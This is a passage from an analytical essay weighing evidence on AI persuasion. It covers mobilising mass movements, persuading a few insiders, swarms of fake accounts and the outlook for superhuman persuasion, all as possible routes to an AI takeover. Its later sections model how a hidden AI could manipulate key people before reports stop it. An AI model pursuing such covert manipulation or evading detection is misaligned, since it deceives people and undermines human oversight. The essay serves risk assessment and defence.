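Combining the figures shows how much exposure matters. Suppose a campaign has an AI text a million voters who disagree with the campaign about an economic policy. The calculation uses the response rate from the midterms, the effect of the open conversation in Kalla's trial, and the share of AI's effect that remained after five to ten months in the contests run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues.

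| Step | Rate | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive the text | | 1,000,000 |
| Reply to it | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Change their answer on the policy | 21% | About 3,600 |
| Still hold the new view months later | 14% | About 500 |

The campaign produces one lasting convert for every 2,000 people it texts. More than 98% of the people texted drop out at the first step. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of replies would bring the total to about 1,000 lasting converts.

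Each rate is uncertain, and the three come from different groups of people. The 1.7% is one campaign's figure for its own voters, and it counts everyone who responded, including any who wrote a single line or told the sender to stop. If only the 10% to 20% who stayed engaged had a real conversation, 1,700 to 3,400 people remain at the second step and 50 to 100 at the end. A campaign that texted its own supporters might get more replies, but it would have fewer people to persuade.

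The 21% comes from people who had joined a study and used a chatbot for eight weeks before the persuasive conversation. Someone who replies to an unexpected text will probably read less carefully. Text messages are also short, and the AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to short, slow replies. The people who reply might be unusually interested in politics, which could make them easier or harder to persuade. Persuasion also changes people's choice of candidate less than their opinions on policy. Given the effect on voting for Harris that Lin and colleagues found, and their estimate of how much of it lasts, 17,000 replies would change about 530 votes at first, of which about 180 would remain changed a month later.

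The 14% comes from British participants' ratings on a 100-point scale. Its interval runs from about 3% to 26%, and that uncertainty alone puts the number of lasting converts between 110 and 930. The 14% may also be too high for a yes-or-no question, because in the experiment by Chen and colleagues the share of supporters fell back faster than the average rating. A campaign that sent its texts in the last week before an election would lose far fewer people at this step, because they would need to hold the view for only a few days.

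Multiplying the three rates also assumes they are independent, and they probably aren't. The people most willing to reply to a stranger may also be the easiest to persuade, and the quickest to change their minds again when someone else texts them.

An effect this small would be almost impossible to see from outside. A campaign could test for it by texting a random half of its list and comparing the two halves later. But 500 converts in a million is a difference of 0.05 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the campaign would need answers from about 16 million people in each half. Knowing people's earlier views would reduce that number, but it would still be in the millions.

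## What it takes to build a movement

The 500 lasting converts in that example would share an opinion about an economic policy and little else. They would not know one another, and nobody would have asked them to do anything. The sociologists David Snow and Pamela Oliver, in a chapter of *Sociological Perspectives on Social Psychology* (Cook, Fine and House, 1995), define a movement as collective action that has some organization and continuity, happens outside institutional channels, and aims to promote or resist change. An AI that needed mass support would need people who act together even when doing so requires sacrifice.

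### Four steps to a demonstration

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema (1987) studied a large Dutch demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles. They split taking part into four steps, which *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) also describes. People have to sympathize with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and manage to go, and some drop out at every step.

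*Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals join movements, reports that 74% of people surveyed opposed the missiles and 4% marched. To take part, opponents needed contact with the peace movement, a belief that marching would achieve something, acquaintances who also meant to go, and no obstacles such as illness or work.

The share of the population that marches is the share who sympathize multiplied by the share of sympathizers who complete the other three steps. Here, 5.4% of sympathizers (4 ÷ 74) completed those steps. The first row of the table shows what happened, and the other rows show what would have happened if organizers had raised only one of the two shares.

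| | Sympathizers | Share of them who march | Share of population who march |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual figures | 74% | 5.4% | 4% |
| Everyone opposes the missiles | 100% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Twice as many sympathizers get through the later steps | 74% | 10.8% | 8% |

Even persuading everyone would have added only about a third to the crowd. That estimate is probably too high, since people whom organizers had just persuaded would be less likely to give up a day than long-standing opponents. The Dutch case is extreme because most people already agreed. A cause that starts with 5% support has far more to gain from persuasion.

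Klandermans distinguishes "consensus mobilization", which is convincing people, from "action mobilization", which is getting them to take part. The petition experiments found a similar split. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) adds that even mass mobilization rarely involves more than a few percent of a population. Surveys in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010 found that 25% to 26% of people had signed a petition in the past year, but only 6% to 7% had joined a lawful demonstration. Signing a petition is the action AI has been best at eliciting, and also the one people take most readily without AI.

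After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, residents formed a group to keep the plant closed and monitor the clean-up, but only 13% of those who agreed with its goals took part. *Micromobilization* lists the reasons the others gave. About a third had never heard of the group (26%) or been invited to join (8%). Another quarter cited family, personal or economic pressures. Only about a fifth gave a reason that a good argument might have answered, such as disliking the group's tactics, feeling powerless, or thinking that others could do the work. People may not know or admit their real reasons, but by their own account, most did not stay out for lack of a persuasive argument.

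### The volunteers who went to Mississippi

Joining a movement can require much more than spending an afternoon at a march. In the summer of 1964, the Freedom Summer project asked volunteers, many of them students, to go to Mississippi and work for Black civil rights. Three civil rights workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner, were murdered. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the project's application forms to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied and then withdrew.

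McAdam found that the applicants who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants than those who didn't go. In a later analysis of 1,068 applications, an applicant's position in activist networks predicted participation better than ideological commitment did, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Soc 924*, an annotated course reading list. McAdam treats agreement with the cause as necessary but not sufficient, with friends and past activism drawing people who already agree into taking part.

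The comparison understates how much conviction matters, because everyone in it had cared enough to apply. Three quarters of the applicants went, whereas one in 19 Dutch opponents of the missiles marched. Conviction may have had most of its effect on who applied. It is also hard to separate the effect of having activist friends from the effect of being the kind of person who has them. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans acknowledge this problem in research on protest in general, most of which is correlational.

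Still, Snow and Oliver call the role of existing ties probably the most firmly established finding in the field. It holds for religious cults, the women's movement, riots and victory celebrations. But isolated people sometimes matter, and at Berkeley, where almost everyone knew an activist, ties could not predict who went to Mississippi.

Social ties seem to work mainly through approval and disapproval. *Micromobilization* reports that friends matter less for passing on news of a march than for making it awkward to stay at home. Friends also hold people to their intentions over time. In a later Dutch petition campaign, 18.2% of people who meant to sign had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8% of the rest never signed, so about 70% did as they intended. The main reasons people changed their minds were weak commitment and a lack of support for the petition among those around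 them. Participants in the AI petition experiments signed or declined within minutes, before friends could influence them.

The kind of network matters even more for secret and violent action. Donatella della Porta's study of 1,200 Italian left-wing terrorists found that people were more likely to join if they already belonged to circles prone to political violence.

### What the AI experiments measured

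The table sets what a movement needs beside the closest thing that researchers have measured for AI.

| What a movement needs | Closest measurement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathy | Policy opinions after one conversation | Up about 13 points at first and 2 points months later |
| Contact with possible recruits | Replies to a campaign's text messages | 1.7% |
| A cheap act | Signing a petition minutes after a conversation | 13 to 20 extra signatures per hundred people |
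| Continued commitment | A second donation months after the conversation | No detectable effect |
| Acts that risk a job, arrest or injury | None | |
| Loyalty under pressure from others | None | |
| Ties among recruits | None | |
| Leaders and organizers | None | |

There is good evidence on the first step and on an easy version of the last. The few figures on reaching people are rough and low. The table's empty rows cover what distinguished the Freedom Summer volunteers from the people who stayed at home.

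The design of the trials explains part of this. Researchers keep participants apart on purpose, because the statistics assume that one person's conversation does not affect another's answers. In a movement, recruits are supposed to affect one another. Suppose that each recruit brings in r others on average, and that those recruit at the same rate. If r is below 1, a campaign that starts with n recruits ends with

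n × (1 + r + r² + …) = n ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose an AI persuades 500 initial recruits, and each recruit brings in r more people on average. The movement reaches a total of 1,000 people if r is 0.5 and 5,000 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, it keeps growing until it runs out of people to recruit. A small change in r can therefore matter more than a large change in how many people the AI persuades directly.

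Nobody has measured r for people whom an AI persuaded. The nearest evidence is discouraging for a would-be recruiter, since models that raised belief in conspiracy theories did not significantly raise people's willingness to post in favour of them. *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) studied more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations. The most active recruiters were committed to the cause and had friends who were open to taking part. People who had been recruited themselves tended to recruit others, but those who had joined through close friends or family recruited less. An AI that approaches strangers might therefore find some good recruiters, but only if those strangers became committed first.

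### How AI might supply the missing parts

An AI could try to become a friend whose approval matters to someone. By talking with that person every day, it could learn what holds them back, remind them of a promise, and show disappointment if they broke it. No trial has tested whether this gets people to make sacrifices. Kalla's covert chatbot was not meant to build a relationship or ask for action, so its weak effect is only partly relevant.

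Research on human activism gives a reason to doubt that closeness to a chatbot would be enough to recruit people to a movement. A 2008 study by Chaeyoon Lim found little evidence that strong ties recruit activists better than weak ones. Ties formed in civic associations did best at recruiting protesters. Lim concludes that influence depends on what a relationship is about and on shared identity. Most people would not see a chatbot as a fellow member of their group unless it pretended to be human.

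That pretence is central to the argument about AI "swarms". In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of cooperating AI agents could infiltrate communities, mimic how people behave in groups, and fabricate consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as several AI agents that keep partly persistent identities, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common aim with some autonomy. This excludes accounts that play different characters but mostly follow human direction. Agents in the most advanced swarms would also revise their own intermediate goals and hand tasks to one another.

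Klandermans notes that people rarely join a protest they expect to be small, so low expectations keep turnout low. A swarm of a few hundred convincing accounts that all promised to come might raise expectations and bring out real people. The accounts might also serve as the acquaintances that the Dutch marchers needed. But if only 40 people came, they would learn that the others were fake or had broken their promises.

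The swarm argument is mostly conjecture, and Schroeder and colleagues say that the ultimate impact is not settled. The Zurich experiment did not test whether a crowd of accounts could make a view seem common or lead anyone to act. The covert operations in OpenAI's 2024 report failed to draw in real people, but humans ran them, so a more capable and autonomous swarm might still succeed.

Organizing is the third missing part, and AI has an advantage in it that does not depend on deceiving anyone. Somebody has to keep the lists, send the reminders and arrange the buses. Klandermans points out that the few activists who do this give most sympathizers a free ride, and that the activists accept this because they think nobody else will do the work. AI agents could do much of it at any hour. They could also invite everyone, which would have helped at Three Mile Island, where a third of sympathizers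 did not know of the group or had not been invited. In a computer simulation that Snow and Oliver describe, a single organizer does better when ties run through one central person, who can easily contact the few people able to contribute most. An assistant with millions of users would be in that position.

No published experiment has measured what happens when AI agents organize people over weeks. The closest tests are the planning prompt in the petition experiments and the writing tool on Change.org, but neither involved meetings, delegated work or a group that had to stay together.

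Klandermans writes that an organizer can build a new network or co-opt an existing one, such as a church or union, and considers co-opting easier. For example, in the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, according to *Micromobilization*, local clergy turned regular church meetings into mass meetings and had finance committees collect money for the movement. An AI that won over a few respected leaders might gain their members' ties and trust without having to build them itself. Klandermans also warns that the co-opted organization may use the campaign for its own ends.

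Social media may have made ties to organizations less necessary. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2024) reviews research showing that people who express political views online are more likely to protest, and that platforms can gather crowds who have no link to any formal group. The link between posting and protesting may exist only because politically active people do both. But if online contact does lead people to protest, an AI could also use it to mobilize them.

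### Rivals, opponents and fellow members

All these possibilities assume that nobody else responds. In most trials only one side gets to argue, but in the real world a rival could use the same models. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that corrected the first more than undid its effect. Still, competing persuaders might not fully cancel out. If one AI moves half the population up ten points and another moves the other half down ten points, the average stays the same while the two halves grow further apart. A movement that needs 4% of people could still find them among those who moved its way.

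Success also creates opponents. Klandermans argues that once a group's identity becomes political, the people around it divide into allies and enemies, and that authorities can make joining riskier by threatening people's jobs or freedom. Support for an initially popular issue may fall once parties and activists fight over it, according to a grant summary on Grantome (a database of research funding) that discusses the Dutch campaign in which millions of people sent postcards against the missiles. If a hidden AI were behind a cause, opponents could also discredit the cause by revealing the AI's role.

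Opposition can also bind a group together. Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine, who studied Pentecostalism and Black Power, listed five factors that help movements spread, including real or perceived opposition and face-to-face recruitment among people who already know each other. A hostile public might therefore strengthen a movement whose members have real ties to each other, but break up a movement of strangers who each talked to the same AI.

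Members who know one another also compare what they have heard. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe networks as places where people discuss politics and settle on a shared account of events. This helps a movement, but it is a problem for an AI that has told each recruit a different story to suit their views. Two recruits who met could discover that their stories differed, and that some of their most enthusiastic comrades had never met anyone in person. The AI could keep its recruits apart, but it would then give up the ties that hold people to promises that are hard to keep. It could also tell everyone the same story and let them meet, but then the story would have to hold up when they questioned it.

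## What the evidence means for an AI takeover

A mass movement is only one way persuasion could help an AI gain power. Most of the writers who first warned about this risk had other ways in mind, and they wrote before anyone had run a large trial of chatbot persuasion.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take over the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, one of them is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. The others are strategic planning, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom calls these "superpowers", and an AI has one only if it is substantially better at it than the rest of civilization combined.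 In his scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares in secret, then carries out its plan openly.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, described how persuasion software could be dangerous even without an AI that has aims of its own. The essay, which Kokotajlo labelled speculation, opens with the writer Wei Dai's prediction that software will one day supply the most convincing arguments for any conclusion to any audience. Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, leaving people collectively somewhat worse at reasoning. Even a small decline could matter, because a society that reasons worse is slower to notice and solve its other problems, including AI safety.

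Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, asked in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) whether dangerous persuasion might arrive before AI that can plan over months. Barnes put the chance of this at 15% for the most powerful kind of persuasion, assuming someone spent about $100 million on it, and called the figure very made-up. Barnes thought the threat from persuasion alone was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from misaligned AI in general, but suggested that about a quarter of possible catastrophes from misaligned AI would involve society-wide persuasion.

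Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more confident about the order of events. He wrote in an October 2023 post, which Tadepalli reproduces, that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence. The order matters because an AI better than people at everything would have many routes to power, while one that was superb only at persuasion would need people to act for it. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen calls AI's influence on people a weak link in several other risks, including loss of control.

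Persuasion alone would not be enough for a takeover. A reader of the online forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what a highly persuasive AI would do with its power if it could not yet run a civilization without people. Another reader answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots, and wait. This plan requires the AI to stay persuasive and undetected until its other abilities catch up. The AI would also have to want power, and experiments in which researchers choose its goals cannot show whether it does.

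### Two meanings of superhuman

"Superhuman persuasion" can mean being better than the best humans at a particular task, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Altman's post did not specify which. Elon Musk seemed to mean the second in an October 2026 post, which Tadepalli also reproduces, where he wrote that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him.

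The 2026 contests meet the first definition for text conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimated how much skill varies within each group of human persuaders, and calculated that a new member of any group would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. This assumes skill is normally distributed, so it may miss a rare, exceptionally skilled persuader. None of the groups included politicians or negotiators.

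The contests do not show the second kind of ability. After talking one-on-one with the AI for 14 minutes, only 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it, even though changing their answer had no consequences for them. Almost all of the average change was gone within ten months.

Other definitions fall between the two. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, reserves the word for AI that is meaningfully better than the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in politics and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, on several important dimensions. Linch does not require the AI to hypnotize people or find words that hijack their brains. Barnes proposed a definition that researchers could test directly. The researchers would warn a person that an AI might lie and show fake evidence, then let the person talk with it as long as they liked. The AI would pass if, about half the time,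 the person came away trusting it more than any other source and still did a few days later.

| Standard | Evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Beats the best available humans at one task | Met in text conversation |
| Clearly beats the best humans at several kinds of influence (Linch) | Not met, in Linch's judgment |
| Wins the lasting trust of half the people warned against it (Barnes) | Untested |
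| Talks almost anyone into almost anything | Not shown |
| Exceeds the rest of civilization combined (Bostrom) | Not shown |

A takeover might not require any of the lower rows. How persuasive the AI would have to be depends on whether it needs many people or only a few.

### Persuading many people

An AI that relied on mass support would have to reach people, change their minds, make the change last, get them to make sacrifices, and coordinate them. The table shows which of these steps the trials support and what evidence would settle the rest.

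| Link | Status | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing opinions in conversation | Shown | |
| Reach | Partly shown | A trial in which an assistant raises the subject itself |
| Lasting change | Partly shown | Repeated conversations with the same people for a year |
| Costly action | Untested | Requests that cost people a day's work or a friend's approval |
| Coordination | Untested | Persuaded people who can meet and organize |

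How many people an AI can reach depends on whether it already has users. An AI that has to approach strangers gets very few replies, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots each week. Even with its own users, an assistant needs an occasion to bring up its cause. In the eight-week trial of hidden persuasion, a chatbot that waited for such occasions had almost no average effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues add that how many people see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive the message is, and that identity checks may keep AI out of some channels.

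The fading of persuasive effects in the follow-up surveys may matter less than it seems. Barnes points out that a persuader does not have to change someone permanently in one attempt, as long as the person trusts the AI above other advisers and comes back before the effect wears off. Daily use of an assistant makes this plausible, though nobody has tested it with an AI that openly argues its case.

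An AI that failed to get people to make sacrifices or coordinate could not make up for it with better arguments. Mass persuasion is also slow and public, so opponents would have time to organize and regulators would have time to react.

A smaller effect on public opinion could still help an AI. It could delay a safety law that was already close to failing without getting people to march, and in a close vote a shift of one or two points might be enough. Linch also worries that people who come to believe false things will handle the arrival of very capable AI badly. This danger needs only the first three links, but it is hard to separate from the effects of ordinary lobbying and propaganda. It makes other dangers worse but is not itself a takeover.

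### Persuading a few people

An AI might need to persuade only a few people in important positions. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress, and that the leaders of AI companies would be the most obvious people to win over. It cites Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte as proof that people can capture a state.

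The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who thought that societies, unlike software, notice a new trick and push back. The writer replies that revolutions happen anyway, and that an AI could fail for years until a crisis gave it a chance. The three dictators show that such a rise to power is possible. They are weak evidence of how likely it is, because history books leave out most of the people who tried and failed, and none of the three had to hide that an AI was behind the cause.

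Still, when an AI needs only one success, a low success rate may be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success, and they produce five on average. But if 1% of the people approached report it, that would be 50 reports on average, and the chance that nobody reports it is practically zero.

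These two results are compatible only if nobody acts on the reports. If the first report ends the campaign, what matters is whether a success or a report comes first. Reports are ten times as common as successes in this example, so a success comes first only one time in eleven. If the organization stops the attempts only after k reports, the chance that the AI has already succeeded is:

1 − (r ÷ (p + r))ᵏ

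Here r is the share of people who report the approach, 1% in this example.

| Reports before the attempts stop | Chance that the AI succeeds first |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 99% |

If an organization acts only after ten reports, halving the success rate of persuasion would lower the AI's chance from 61% to 39%, as would doubling the share of people who report. Acting on the first report would lower it to 9%. An organization that expects such attempts therefore gains more from acting on the first report than from making its staff somewhat harder to persuade.

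The example probably overstates the AI's chances. There may not be 5,000 people whose help would be decisive. If there are only 100, the same rates give the AI about a 10% chance of success and a 63% chance that at least one person reports it. One person's consent may also not be enough. If an action needs two people's approval and the AI has to persuade them independently, the chance of success per attempt drops to one in a million, and the chance over 5,000 attempts is 0.5%. Colleagues influence one another, though, so the second person may be easier to persuade than the first.

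The attempts might also affect one another. An AI could learn from its failures and succeed more often, but news of one attempt would put everyone else on guard.

### Why the trials can't supply these probabilities

The figures of 0.1% and 1% are invented, and the persuasion trials cannot supply real ones because they report averages, which do not show how unevenly people respond. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in ten moved a hundred. Only the second would interest a persuader who needs a few firm converts.

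Even a complete distribution of ratings would not be enough to estimate how many people would agree to a harmful favour. Suppose willingness to do the favour follows a normal distribution, and only people more than three standard deviations above the average, or 0.13% of people, would agree. If a conversation shifted everyone by 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the effect in many trials, 0.47% would agree, or 3.5 times as many. If the threshold were four standard deviations, the same conversation would raise the share fivefold, but only to 0.016%. The same average shift therefore leads to shares that differ by a factor of about 30, depending on the threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, or whether willingness to betray an employer follows a normal distribution.

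The volunteers were also strangers with nothing to lose and no reason to be on guard, whereas an engineer or auditor has a job, colleagues and usually some training. The trials provide even less evidence about how many people would report an approach, because the volunteers had nobody to report to. Some people in the trial by Sabour and colleagues mentioned signs of a hidden motive, but that doesn't show they would have told a security team.

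No ethical trial can ask people to do something truly dangerous, so trials can't measure how often an AI would persuade them to do it. Trials can be large enough to put a low ceiling on a success rate. If researchers made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.1%, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 6,923 persuadees. Companies already run a mild version of such a trial when they send their own staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks and who reports them. The same method with a conversational AI would measure how often people comply with small requests and how often they report them, but not how they would respond to serious ones.

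*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis", in which users of existing chatbots develop delusions and damage their own lives, as clear evidence that humans are "hackable". These cases show that a chatbot can have an extreme influence on some people, but nobody has a reliable count, so the rate is unknown. If there were 10,000 cases among 500 million users, the rate would be 0.002%, a fiftieth of the rate in the example. The users were probably more vulnerable than average, and the AI had not picked them for their positions. On the other hand, the chatbots were not trying to recruit anyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) also mentions an incident in July 2026 in which an Anthropic AI agent manipulated people, but a rate can't be estimated from one incident either.

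An AI may not need to deceive the people it approaches. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both sides and show them honest evidence that it does, much as a trader profits by matching buyers with sellers. Since a very capable AI could find many such bargains, Binder expects it to become superhuman at persuasion through honest means alone. This works well for ordinary favours but much less well for a takeover, which would harm most of the people whose help the AI needs, so the AI would have to avoid mentioning that harm. It might still make a real bargain with someone who expected to gain from the takeover while others lost.

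### Will AI keep getting more persuasive?

Both routes become more dangerous if AI's persuasive ability keeps growing, and researchers disagree about whether it will. People who expect it to grow can point to a clear trend from the early trials, when models about matched ordinary writers, to 2026, when they beat champion debaters. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI seldom stops improving near the human level. They write that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

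Go is easier to master than persuasion because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules decide who won. Persuasion has to be learned from people, who are slow and expensive. But Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations, less than 1/500 as many, to train a reward model that raised a small model's persuasive effect by half. Nobody has published results from training on anywhere near 30 million conversations.

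Such training would probably first improve a model's ability to change what people say right after a conversation. Barnes notes that this is a poor signal, because it is short-term and may differ from what people really believe. The later trials support this concern, since most of the immediate change in opinion faded and the instructions that changed opinions most were not the best at getting signatures. A developer who wanted lasting commitment would have to wait months for each outcome, and one who wanted people to take personal risks would have to find participants willing to take them.

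Experiments may also understate what current models can do. In an October essay, Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from the forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI's raters placed GPT-4o's replies at about the 78th percentile of human replies, while the Zurich bots performed at about the 98th percentile of real users. Linch thinks the second test is more realistic because its bots lied, as an AI trying to take over would. The point about deception is fair, but the gap between the percentiles proves little because the two tests measured different things.

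The main evidence on the other side is that the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers limited its responses to human speed and length. But Techdirt argues from the same experiment that AI should become more persuasive, because its speed and knowledge are still improving.

An AI would gain little by writing faster, because the limit is now how fast people read. Six exchanges at the unrestricted AI's usual length come to about 1,760 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes roughly seven minutes, half of the typical 14-minute conversation. If the AI wrote twice as much, reading would take up the whole conversation and leave no time to reply.

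The gain would also be small, because persuasion in these contests rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims to the slowed AI's 12, which is 1.6 doublings, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. If the claims caused the whole difference, each doubling added about 2.6 points, so going from 37 claims to 74 would add fewer than three points.

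There may be more room to improve the quality of claims than their number, since the coached debaters tied with the slowed AI while making far fewer claims. Sceptics have to concede this, and also that the experiment limited only one of the AI's advantages, its speed. A model running at its natural speed keeps its lead, and a misaligned AI would not face the experiment's speed limit.

People's limited attention is a firmer constraint on persuading the public. Simon and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect that it, along with settled views, will keep restricting mass persuasion, however good the arguments become. But limited attention protects people much less from an AI they work with. An engineer who spends all day with an AI assistant has to read what it writes to do the job.

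Competing AIs might cancel each other out, as they do when a second chatbot corrects the first one's falsehoods. This defence works best in public debates, where the other side knows what it has to answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that when both sides of a contest use the same systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them, which decide what their models will argue for. If the models were misaligned, two copies of one model might not oppose each other. Barnes hoped that people could use AI to filter out manipulative content, but thought this would very likely need progress in making AI trustworthy. The defence would then depend on solving part of the problem it was meant to guard against.

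There is also an evolutionary reason to doubt that AI will become much more persuasive. Barnes argues that humans have long gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy tricks left to discover. Secret programmes such as the CIA's MKUltra looked for them without much success. But Barnes also thinks that friends and partners change people's views far more than strangers do, and that the shortage of human time has limited this kind of influence. An AI companion would remove that shortage without any new trick. Skeptics therefore have to explain why long relationships with AI would influence people less than long relationships with other people do, although no long trial has yet found that AI relationships have this effect.

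Even if AI keeps getting more persuasive, it may be able to fully automate AI research before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, the reverse of the order Altman predicted. Linch now thinks this is somewhat more likely than before, according to a note added to the December essay after new reports on how much AI was speeding up AI research. If that happens, the first AI able to persuade people far better than any human would probably also be a superb planner and programmer. Barnes argued in 2021 that manipulation would then be just one of the tools such a system could use to gain power, and that people should worry mainly about its aims. Linch still counts persuasion among the most important abilities to watch, but now leans towards pausing AI development as the more urgent priority.
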